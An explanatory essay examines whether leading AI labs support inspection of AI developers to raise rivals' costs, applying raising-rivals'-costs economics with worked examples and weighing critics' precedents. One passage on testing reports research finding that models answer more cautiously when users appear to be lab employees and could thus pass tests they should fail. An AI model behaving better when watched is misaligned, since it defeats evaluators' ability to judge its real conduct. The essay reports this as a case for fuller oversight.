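# Do Leading AI Companies Support Inspection to Raise Their Rivals' Costs?

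## What inspection of AI developers means, and who the incumbents and rivals are

Inspection of AI developers means letting outsiders check how a company builds and releases its models. The outsiders may be auditors, specialist testing groups, government scientists or, in some proposals, officials of an international body. They may read documents, test models, work among the company's staff or visit the data centres where it trains models. An inspection regime is the set of rules, in national law or a treaty, that gives them the right to do this.

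Companies seldom ask to be inspected. Inspection takes up staff time, exposes trade secrets and can delay a product, and most firms accept it because the law requires it. In 2026, however, several leading AI developers asked for it. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that every frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind) host a resident team of outside evaluators. He committed Anthropic to the plan at once and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Later in September, six large companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

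Not everyone in the industry welcomed this. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, called the dominant companies "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026). The dispute is over whether those companies want inspection because they think their technology is dangerous or because their competitors would find inspection harder to bear.

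### Forms of inspection

"Inspection" covers arrangements that require very different things of a firm. In the lightest, a document audit, an auditor reads the company's written safety policy and its records, and reports whether the company did what it promised. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five large developers and found that Google wants something close to this, a yearly audit by an established audit firm that would at first look mainly at whether the company had followed its own stated process. Anthropic's proposal requires more paperwork. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026), large developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a government agency within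 15 days. They would also have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them.

This kind of inspection mostly takes up staff time, because someone has to write the reports, keep the records and answer the auditor's questions. The company discloses few secrets, and a yearly audit need not delay a release. But an auditor may not learn much this way. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than an auditor with none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Krywko also points out that the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Until it has one, the cost of an audit requirement will be hard to estimate.

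Testing before release goes further, because evaluators work with the model itself and try to draw out dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in software. In May 2026 the US government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models this way (CGTN, 2026). The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. By August the White House had a voluntary framework under which companies can hand over advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). Officials would not publish the framework, according to the headline of Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so smaller developers could not look up what the tests would involve.

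A firm that submits to testing needs engineers to set up access and support the testers. It also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the product. It may also have to wait, and how much that matters depends on what follows a bad result. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a release. OpenAI wants the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation to become the government's main testing body, but does not address whether the center could block releases. Google wants developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision.

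Testing also has a technical weakness. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found that models behaved differently when the user's apparent identity changed but the task stayed the same. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. A model that behaves better in front of its examiners can pass tests it should fail, which is one reason to want inspectors who can see more than the finished product.

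Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside the company, are meant to fill that gap. Amodei says such a team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended) during and after training. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

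One METR assessment, which overlapped with the start of this arrangement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and included about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. That is a trivial expense for a company of Anthropic's size, but the assessment covered only one question at one company. Chiodo thinks a proper audit team would have to mirror the development team role for role, which would be a much larger undertaking.

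The more sensitive problem was the risk of leaking secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Any developer that gives evaluators this much access has the same worry, and a small firm whose whole advantage is one training method may have more to lose from a leak than a large firm with many methods.

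In data-centre checks, inspectors or automatic records would establish how many chips a site holds and whether anybody is using them for a training run large enough to come under the rules. Such rules usually apply above a set amount of training computation, called a compute threshold. Microsoft proposed something of this kind in 2023: licences for the data centres that train powerful models, advance notice of large training runs, and a duty on cloud providers to know who their customers are. The burden falls first on the data centre's owner, but the check also affects every developer that rents space there. Delay also comes at a different point, since a licence can hold up a project before training begins.

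Treaty inspection would apply some of these methods across borders, so that each government could check that the others were keeping an agreement. No such treaty covers AI. The third step of Amodei's plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and he concedes that verifying compliance would be hard. Pielemeier and colleagues note Anthropic's interest in an agreement with China to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The agreement would be modelled on SALT, the Cold War arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Treaty inspection is the most intrusive arrangement for a company, because the inspectors might include nationals of a rival power. The nearest working model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors enter private chemical plants.

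### Incumbents and rivals

An incumbent is a company that already leads its market. In AI, the incumbents are the frontier labs and the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that own very large data centres and rent them out. Google and Microsoft belong to both groups because they sell computing power to other developers and build their own models, so checks on data centres and checks on models would both apply to them. METR's best guess was that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. If that is right, a newcomer must improve faster than before to catch up with Anthropic, with or without inspection.

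The incumbents disagree about oversight. In Meta's main policy statement, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release and does not mention external audits. He would instead have companies give the government models that are still being trained, and technical staff to go with them. Anyone who argues that "big AI" wants inspection in order to crush everyone else has to explain why one of the biggest companies is not asking for it.

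Their rivals fall into three groups, and the first is startups. Cohere, for example, is not widely known, but Gomez says its systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. Whether a firm like this would face inspection depends on where the threshold lies. Anthropic wants the heavy obligations to fall only on developers whose models could pose catastrophic risks. It also proposes to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually to replace compute thresholds with capability tests, because it thinks dangerous models will probably need less computation over time. A startup that the rules don't cover today could therefore be covered later, even if it hasn't grown.

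Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter them. This makes inspection difficult for reasons unrelated to money. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are public, and an inspector's approval of the original does not cover the thousands of versions that others may make from it. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, released a letter supporting open-weight models. Nichols (2026) reported in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that AI's biggest players had signed it, except Anthropic. Google was among the supporters. Several incumbents have therefore publicly supported the kind of model that inspection is supposed to help them suppress, although signing a letter commits them to little.

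The remaining group is foreign competitors, which in American debates mostly means Chinese ones. It overlaps with the open-weight group, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. American executives describe their own country as ahead, but not comfortably. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead, which implies that a 30-day testing window could too. Amodei believes the leading companies could slow down without giving up the American lead, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he couples talks with China to continued export controls. Both men have a commercial interest in how Washington sees the race, so their estimates of the gap deserve some caution.

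### Regulatory capture

What Gomez suspects is usually called regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the industry it is meant to restrain. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This contradicted the ordinary view that governments regulate to protect the public and industries resist. One of the most valuable things the state can do for a business is keep newcomers out, which the business cannot do for itself.

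*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this to AI. A badly designed technology law brings large benefits to a few companies and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else, so only those companies bother to organise. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules that are supposed to bind them, and concludes that courts should mostly apply general law, such as fraud and negligence law, to AI.

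The AI case does not fit Stigler's formula neatly, for two reasons. First, he wrote as though an industry had a single interest, whereas some AI developers accuse others of capturing the rules at their expense. Second, capture can also mean that inspectors become lenient with the companies they inspect. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Capture of this kind would make a regime too lenient with incumbents, which is a different problem from being too hard on their rivals, though a regime could have both problems.

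### Intent, effect and merit

A regulatory moat is a legal requirement that protects established firms because newcomers find it harder to meet. Critics who call inspection a regulatory moat are often making three claims at once: that the leading companies support inspection in order to exclude rivals (intent), that the rule would exclude rivals whatever anyone intended (effect), and that the rule is therefore a bad one (merit).

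None of these follows from the others. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly stressed that regulation should spare smaller companies away from the frontier. Even if he is sincere, a fixed compute threshold could burden small firms unintentionally once computing became cheap enough for them to cross it. A company might also back a rule in the hope of shutting others out, only for the legislature to exempt them. A rule that does shut firms out may still be worth having. Drug licensing keeps out firms that cannot afford clinical trials, and most people accept that in exchange for medicines that work. A rule that burdened nobody could still be worthless if its inspectors never found anything.

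The claims also need different evidence. Intent can be tested by looking at which detailed provisions companies ask for in a bill, and whether they accept terms that hurt them or spare their rivals. Effect can be measured by compliance costs and by which firms enter or leave the market. Judging merit requires estimating how much harm inspection would prevent and weighing that against any loss of competition.

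Gomez's essay shows how easily claims about intent and effect merge. He writes that some people use fear of AI "to serve their own ends", a claim about intent, and within a few lines that the big companies want to "dictate the terms for everyone else", a claim about effect. Yet he also says that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them, so he may not object to inspection itself if others write the rules. Dickinson's argument hardly depends on bad intent, since in his account ordinary lobbying is enough to produce rules that entrench incumbents.

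Evidence of intent is particularly hard to interpret. Anthropic redacted anything that might "accelerate other AI developers", but a firm would do that whether it was guarding its lead or sincerely believed AI was advancing too fast.

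## How a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs

A lab that asks for inspection will have to bear costs of its own. If its purpose is to hurt competitors, it must expect to gain more than it spends. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for a strategy in which a firm profits by increasing its competitors' costs more than its own. They developed the theory for antitrust law, and it has fairly exact conditions that many rules fail to meet, even when they burden small firms more than large ones.

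### The coal wage case

The theory grew out of a dispute over miners' wages. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), the partners in a coal company accused the miners' union and certain large coal operators of conspiring to get rid of smaller companies. The alleged plan was to impose one wage agreement on the whole industry, whether or not a company could afford it.

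The economist Oliver Williamson explained in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968) why large coal operators might want to pay higher wages. They used more machinery and less labour per ton than small operators did. Suppose a mechanised mine needs one hour of labour for each ton of coal and a small mine needs three. If wages rise by a dollar an hour at both, the cost per ton rises by one dollar at the large mine and three dollars at the small one. As long as the market still needs the small mines' coal, the price has to cover their costs, so it rises by about three dollars. The large operator therefore earns about two dollars more per ton.

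It is less clear whether the coal companies actually did this. On retrial, the court found too little evidence for the antitrust claims, according to the legal database CompFox's summary, *Lewis v. Pennington*. But in a related case about much the same alleged scheme, a jury found against the union and Consolidation Coal, the country's largest producer, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the judgment of about $7.6 million in *South-East Coal Company v. Consolidation Coal Company*.

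### The central condition

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, generalized Williamson's case into a model of an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Each competitor is too small to affect the price, so it produces until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. The dominant firm serves the remaining demand, which economists call its residual demand.

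Now a rule raises everyone's costs. The small firms supply less at any given price, and some of their customers turn to the dominant firm. It can therefore sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. Its own average cost has also gone up, though, and since its profit is the gap between price and average cost multiplied by the quantity it sells, it gains if

rise in price > rise in its own average cost,

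with both measured at the quantity it was selling before the rule. Once the rule is in force the firm can also change its output, and it will do so only if that increases its profit further. For this reason the condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Scheffman and Higgins, in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, later pointed out: a rule that fails the test at the old output might still pay at a new one.

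How far the price rises depends on three things: the rivals' share of the market (s), how strongly their supply responds to price (f), and how strongly customers' demand responds to price (e). Salop and Scheffman's result can be written as

rise in price = rise in rivals' marginal cost × sf / (sf + e),

where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. If rivals hold half the market, with f = 2 and e = 1, the fraction is one half. A rule that adds 10 to the rivals' costs then lifts the price by 5, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than 5. If customers are readier to go without, so that e = 3, the price rises by only 2.5. At the extreme, when any price increase would drive all the customers away, the dominant firm gains nothing however badly the rule hurts its rivals.

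Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, turned the idea of raising rivals' costs into a two-step test for courts. A judge should first ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether those higher costs let the firm charge more than the competitive price. They expected few complaints to pass both steps. The second step is easy to forget in arguments about AI. A law that raises costs for every American startup would do little for an American incumbent if customers could switch to a Chinese or open-weight model that the law didn't cover.

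Salop and Scheffman considered raising rivals' costs a better strategy than predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells below cost until a smaller one goes bankrupt. A firm that prices below cost loses money at once, usually more than its victim because it sells more, and can only hope to recover it later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market. A legal requirement is also hard to reverse, so competitors have no reason to expect relief soon. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

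### Two firms

Frontier AI has a few large developers that watch each other closely, so a model with a fringe of tiny competitors doesn't fit it well. Economists usually model such a market as quantity competition, in which each firm decides how much to produce based on what it expects the others to produce, and total output determines the price.

Suppose the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the two firms' combined output, and each unit costs either firm 10 to make. Each firm then produces 30 units. The price is 40, and each earns a margin of 30 on 30 units, or 900. In general, if the incumbent's unit cost is c₁ and the rival's is c₂, the incumbent produces

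q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3,

and its profit is the square of that number. (The numbers here and below are invented to show the mechanism and are not estimates of what AI inspection costs.)

Inspection now adds 2 to the incumbent's unit cost and 10 to the rival's. The incumbent's output rises to 32 and the rival's falls to 24. The price rises from 40 to 44. The incumbent now earns 1,024, a gain of 124, while the rival earns 576, a loss of 324. Customers pay 10% more and buy 56 units instead of 60. The incumbent pays 2 more for each unit but receives 4 more, so it would be willing to lobby for the rule even if inspectors found nothing.

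The incumbent gains only if the rule raises the rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own, because the incumbent's cost counts twice in the formula for q₁ and the rival's counts once. If the increases are 2 for the incumbent and 4 for the rival, the incumbent still sells 30 units and earns 900. If they are 2 and 3, it earns about 880, so it should oppose the rule even though the rule hurts the rival more. Critics of AI inspection therefore can't establish that a large developer would profit from a rule just by showing that the rule falls more heavily on smaller ones.

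This is Salop and Scheffman's condition applied to two firms. If the incumbent keeps its output at 30, the rival cuts its output by half of its cost increase, and the price rises by the same amount. For the incumbent to profit, half of the rival's cost increase must therefore be larger than the incumbent's full cost increase.

The example also assumes that customers don't value inspection. If a bank would pay more for a model that outsiders had examined, demand would rise along with costs. Suppose inspection adds 2 to both firms' unit costs and customers will pay 5 more per unit. Both firms then earn 961 instead of 900. An incumbent could therefore want such a rule purely for profit without gaining at anyone's expense.

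### Fixed costs

Much of the cost of inspection does not rise with sales. An auditor's report or a secure room for evaluators costs about the same whether a model has ten thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost like this gives a firm no reason to sell less, because once it has paid for the audit, serving one more customer costs what it did before. So the rival does not cut back, the price stays the same, and both firms make less profit.

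*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that an incumbent can still profit, but only if the added cost drives a competitor out or keeps one from entering. With the same demand and the same unit cost of 10, five identical firms that each bear a fixed cost of 200 would each earn 225 before the fixed cost and 25 after it. A sixth firm would reduce everyone's earnings before the fixed cost to about 165, which is less than 200, so it stays out. The table shows what happens when a rule adds to each firm's fixed cost, assuming that a firm leaves when it can no longer make a profit.

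| Added fixed cost | Firms that remain | Net profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 25 | 4 | 99 |
| 100 | 4 | 24 |
| 130 | 3 | 176 |
| 300 | 3 | 6 |

An added cost of 10 drives no firm out and leaves all five worse off. At 25, one firm leaves, and each of the other four nets almost four times what it did before. Hviid and Olczak prove that a cost just large enough to remove one firm raises the survivors' profits in a wide range of models, because each departure helps the remaining firms more than the one before it. At 100, four firms still remain, but each nets 24, slightly less than it started with, because the rule costs it 100 and losing a competitor gains it only 99. The next firm doesn't leave until the added cost reaches 124, and at 130 the remaining three net about 176 each.

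A fixed cost benefits the incumbent only if enough rivals leave to make up for what the incumbent itself pays. To use inspection this way, an incumbent would need to know its competitors' finances well, and legislators would have to set the cost within a fairly narrow range. This makes a precise plot to drive out existing rivals less plausible than it sounds.

Keeping newcomers out of a growing market is easier. Suppose demand grows to P = 110 − Q, so that a sixth firm could enter and all six would net about 4 each. A rule that adds only 5 to the fixed cost makes entry unprofitable, and the five existing firms net about 73 each. Such a small cost is enough to deter the entrant because it would barely have made a profit without the rule. An AI startup with strong backing and a good product might expect to earn enough to enter anyway.

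Hviid and Olczak show that a rule can leave the incumbent better off even if it raises the incumbent's own fixed cost by more than its rivals'. In the five-firm example, if the rule cost the incumbent 60 and the others 25 each, the incumbent would net 64 after one of them left, up from its original 25. A less efficient firm can also push out a more efficient one if the difference between them is not too large. Both results assume that the incumbent itself will stay. That assumption needs defending in a model with identical firms, but a frontier lab with large revenues would plainly outlast a small developer. The results also assume that a firm can avoid the cost by leaving, since money already spent on compliance gives a rival no reason to leave.

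They warn officials that firms have an incentive to "gold-plate" regulation, or make it more elaborate than its purpose requires. A firm that argues for a rule against its own apparent interest may be public-spirited, or it may expect the rule to leave it with fewer competitors.

### Who wins the contest over a rule

Somebody has to persuade a legislature to pass the rule, and the firms that stand to lose will try to stop them. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats this contest as an auction. The bids are lobbying, litigation, expert reports and campaign contributions, or credible threats to spend money on them. A firm will bid up to the amount it expects to gain or lose from the rule.

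Whether the rule passes depends on how the legislature behaves. If the incumbent has captured the legislature completely, the rule passes whenever the incumbent gains. If the legislature sides with the higher bidder, the rule passes only if the incumbent gains more than its rivals lose. If the legislature refuses to harm any producer, the rule passes only if no firm in the industry loses.

In the two-firm example, the incumbent would pay up to 124 for inspection and the rival would pay up to 324 to prevent it. Only a captured legislature would pass the rule. If the higher bid wins, the rival defeats it. In general, an incumbent can outbid its rivals only when the rule raises the industry's total profits, and in this example the rule lowers them from 1,800 to 1,600.

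The contest is very different when the added cost is fixed. If an added cost of 25 drives out one of five firms, the four survivors gain 74 each, or 296 together, while the firm that leaves loses only the 25 it was earning. The survivors can easily outbid a marginal competitor like this because it has so little to lose. Salop and colleagues make a similar point about firms that have not yet entered the market, which they call a "better buy" than established rivals. An established firm has already paid for its equipment and will spend heavily to protect the profits that equipment earns. A potential entrant has less to lose, but keeping it out benefits the incumbent just as much. If this is right, inspection is more likely to keep out future developers than to drive out a company like Cohere, which already has a business to defend.

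The auction is a simplification that leaves out customers, on the assumption that they are too numerous and scattered to organise. It also assumes that each side can pool its money, whereas in practice every firm would prefer that the others pay for the lobbying. A handful of frontier labs may cooperate more easily than hundreds of startups, which would favour the labs. But a single large opponent can do a lot of damage on its own, and the large companies do not all want the same thing, as Meta's rejection of review before release shows.

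Which rule an incumbent asks for also depends on how much it must spend to get it. Salop and colleagues compare a harsh rule that brings the incumbent 100 and costs its rivals 80 with a milder one that brings it 90 and costs them 50. If the threat of outspending its rivals is enough to win, the incumbent prefers the harsh rule. If it has to spend as much as they stand to lose, it prefers the milder rule, which leaves it 40 instead of 20. A purely selfish incumbent might therefore offer concessions to smaller firms to weaken their opposition.

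An incumbent can gain more from a burdensome rule than from government money. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, compared the options for a monopolist that earns a profit of 8 and faces ten potential entrants. If the government subsidises every unit, the entrants collect the subsidy too, competition passes it on to customers, and the monopolist's profit falls to zero. The same happens if the government buys some of the product at the market price. A barrier that keeps the entrants out preserves the profit and costs the government little beyond administration. Rasmusen and Zupan assume that the incumbents are organised enough to bargain with the government, but note that in some markets, "perhaps most", no group is organised enough to do so.

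### How often the strategy works

Many economists and judges doubt that firms often succeed in raising their rivals' costs. Donald Boudreaux, then at George Mason University, made this case in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* in 1990. He argued that the theory's weak point is that it treats the victims as passive. Suppose a firm offers a supplier $50 for each unit that the supplier refuses to sell to a rival. The rival can offer $51 for the opposite promise, the first firm can answer with $52, and so on. By the end, the supplier has collected the profits that the scheme was supposed to create, so even a firm that won and became a monopolist would earn only normal profits.

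Krattenmaker and Salop had already replied to this kind of argument in *Exclusion and Antitrust*. They wrote that if a rival has to pay suppliers to avoid exclusion, the payments themselves raise its costs. They added that much of the harm falls on customers, who do not bid, so the rivals will bid less than the total harm from exclusion. Boudreaux still objected that the first firm has to pay too, so no firm gains an advantage over another.

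Boudreaux was writing about private contracts for supplies, such as a juice maker's oranges, rather than laws, but part of his argument still applies. Rivals can lobby too, and an incumbent that spent 150 to win the two-firm contest would have lost money, since the rule is worth only 124 to it. But once a legislature has passed a law, a startup cannot buy an exemption by outbidding the incumbent, and it cannot get permission to operate from anyone else unless it moves abroad.

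Twenty years on, Scheffman, one of the theory's inventors, and his co-author Higgins concluded that its logic was sound but that there was little evidence of real harm. Firms complain constantly about their competitors, and most of what they complain about is ordinary competition. Scheffman had learned this in his first years at the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, when he helped to develop a theory that the major oil companies were squeezing independent petrol sellers. The companies' documents were full of worry about the independents and hints about shutting them out. Yet the independents were gaining market share, largely because the majors were selling them more and more petrol. Similarly, an AI company's internal memo about "moats" would not by itself show that the company was harming its rivals.

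Scheffman and Higgins found no convincing evidence that the strategy had been a significant problem, except where firms used government to exclude competitors or raise their costs. They suspected that even Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wanted to leave the theory "to the academy", would support action against firms that manipulated government or the courts. Krattenmaker and Salop likewise observed that, apart from one famous case, the clearest examples of exclusion mainly involved the misuse of government processes. The sceptics' general doubts are therefore a weak defence for a company that lobbies for a law. But they were thinking of misuse, such as obtaining patents improperly. An open campaign for a safety rule differs from that, and whether it amounts to misuse depends partly on whether the rule is any good.

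### Predictions

Salop and colleagues hoped that their model would help to separate rules that serve an industry from rules that correct a market failure, such as a danger that companies impose on everyone else. If a rule could not plausibly raise both rivals' costs and the incumbent's profits, exclusion does not explain it. But if it could, the model cannot show whether exclusion, a market failure, or both explain the rule. An incumbent that wants inspection as a barrier to rivals should still behave differently in some respects from one that wants it for safety.

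- It should back the costly version. Where a cheap test and an expensive one would tell inspectors the same thing, a company worried only about safety would choose the cheap one. A company that wants a barrier would choose the expensive one, provided that the expense falls mainly on others. It has little reason to accept burdens that fall on itself alone. In the two-firm example, an incumbent that volunteered for inspection at a cost of 2 per unit, while its rival did nothing, would see its profit fall from 900 to about 822. Volunteering makes sense as a barrier only if it helps to bring about a rule for everyone.

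- It should oppose relief for small firms, such as exemptions, higher thresholds, free government testing or public money for compliance. Relief of this kind removes the cost difference from which the incumbent profits. The prediction is weaker where opponents are strong, because the incumbent may then concede an exemption in order to get the rest of the rule through. The details matter in that case: an exemption for firms that were never going to compete with the incumbent gives away nothing.

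- It should care a great deal about coverage. If a close substitute escapes the rule, customers can switch to it and the price cannot rise. Unfortunately, a company worried about safety would also want the rule to cover every dangerous model, so this tells the two apart only when the incumbent wants to cover competitors whose models pose little danger.

- Its rivals should resist, and the ones with the most profit to lose should resist hardest. Firms that do not yet exist will be silent, so a lack of protest from them proves nothing. If established rivals welcome a rule, it probably does not hurt them much, with one exception. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, showed that a rule can sometimes raise the profits of the supposed victims as well, because it lifts the price by more than it adds to their average costs. They thought "collusive" could be a better word than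 "predatory" for that situation. The companies would then all support the rule, and the objections would have to come from their customers.

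## The case that leading labs want inspection as a barrier to rivals

When Amodei called for compulsory inspection in September 2026, he also asked for a waiver of antitrust law so that the largest labs could agree to slow down. Critics see the two requests as one commercial plan, in which the leading companies would hold their positions by agreement while anyone trying to catch up would have to pay for inspection. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, argued that the labs wanted "barriers to entry" to protect their lead from newcomers, and that the antitrust request on top of that should make everyone "deeply suspicious" (quoted in Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026).

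### Gomez's argument

Aidan Gomez's essay for Cohere makes the fullest version of the charge. Gomez accepts much of what the labs say. He expects AI to transform medicine, power grids and infrastructure within a generation, and he warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. But he disagrees with the labs about who should deal with the danger. He argues that a handful of Silicon Valley companies want to set safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology advances. He says they need relief from competition law to do this and are using fear to get it, and that governments have granted similar privileges twice before, with bad results. He concludes that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", and he wants standards based on scientific evidence instead.

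Two days later, at an investment summit in Toronto, he said people should be on their guard whenever a chief executive asks for antitrust law to be loosened temporarily in their own favour (L'Écho de Laval, *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA*, 2026).

Gomez also has a commercial interest. Cohere promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that countries and companies should not depend on foreign providers, and distrust of the big American labs is good for that business. Fortune (2026) reported that Cohere is buying the German developer Aleph Alpha in a deal that would value the combined company at around $20 billion. Inspection would take up Cohere's staff time and might expose its methods, although the heavy obligations in Anthropic's proposal may not apply to it. A slowdown at the frontier would help Cohere catch up. A purely selfish rival might therefore welcome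 a slowdown, so Gomez's objection makes most commercial sense if he expects the leaders' rules to apply to Cohere too.

### The two precedents

Gomez's first precedent dates from 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, needed a way to measure the risk of bonds held by brokers. It relied on ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Gomez writes that the SEC never published criteria by which other firms could qualify, that bond issuers paid for the ratings, and that 25 years later there were still only three agencies. These agencies then gave their top ratings to the mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis.

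Most of this is right. The SEC proposed formal criteria in 1997 but never adopted them, and applicants had no clear procedure until Congress created one in 2006. But four more agencies won recognition between 1982 and 1992, and the number fell back to three because mergers absorbed all four. The agencies had also begun charging issuers in the early 1970s, before the SEC gave them any privilege. Nor is it clear that more competition would have produced better ratings, since an issuer with a choice of agencies can pick the most generous one. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

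The larger difficulty for Gomez is that the SEC's barrier protected the evaluators from competition, not the companies they rated. The lesson for AI would be that governments should not give METR or a few audit firms a permanent privilege and let the labs pay them. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who alleges that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, METR might be lenient with Anthropic, but METR would hurt Cohere only if it were also stricter with Cohere or too expensive for it.

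The second precedent is closer to the antitrust request. European law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but the European Commission can exempt whole categories of them. From 1985 it exempted agreements between carmakers and their dealers, so carmakers could choose their dealers, assign them territories and forbid them to supply unauthorised resellers. According to Gomez, the carmakers argued that they needed control over who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex, safety-critical machines. The Commission reasoned similarly, stressing that cars need expert maintenance and repair.

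This history supports his suspicion of temporary waivers. The 1985 exemption had a ten-year term, but the Commission kept replacing or extending it. The Commission didn't begin to make carmakers share technical information with independent garages until 1995, and it went much further in 2002. But the exemption covered agreements between a carmaker and its own dealers. It never let Volkswagen and Renault agree on how many cars to build, and it harmed garages and resellers rather than other carmakers. So neither precedent shows a leading producer using safety inspection to shut out other producers, which is what Gomez most needs to show.

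### Generic drugs

In the Washington Examiner column *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, asked readers to imagine drug companies designing the approval process for generic drugs and making it so expensive that none ever reached the market. He argued that independent testing of AI would work the same way because only rich companies could pay for it. Anthropic could staff a complicated compliance programme, he wrote, but "a ten-person start-up cannot".

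Miller presents the drug story as a hypothetical, but something similar has happened. The US Food and Drug Administration restricts the distribution of some dangerous medicines to protect patients. A generic maker needs samples of the original to prove that its copy is equivalent, and some brand-name companies excluded competitors by citing the restrictions as a reason not to sell any. In 2019 Congress gave generic makers the right to sue for samples.

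The comparison is weaker for the testing itself. A generic has the same active ingredient as an approved drug, so repeating the original trials would teach regulators little, and American law has not required it since 1984. A new AI model has no approved original, and a small developer's model could be as dangerous as a large developer's. Miller's point applies better to a startup that lightly adapts a model inspectors have examined, though even a light adaptation can remove safeguards.

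Miller is a regulatory adviser who could gain business from complicated rules or from clients who oppose them, so his personal stake is harder to guess than Gomez's.

### An investor, a former executive and a columnist

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, says he is proud to be an investor in Anthropic. He nevertheless told a Reuters event in Austin that "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* He was objecting mainly to people close to Anthropic and OpenAI who fund outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. If inspection shut out Anthropic's rivals, his shares should be worth more, so he is arguing against his own interest on this point, which makes him a somewhat better witness than Gomez. But his venture firm, 8VC, also backs other technology companies, which might suffer if a few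 labs controlled the market, and owning shares in Anthropic does not mean he knows why its executives support a rule.

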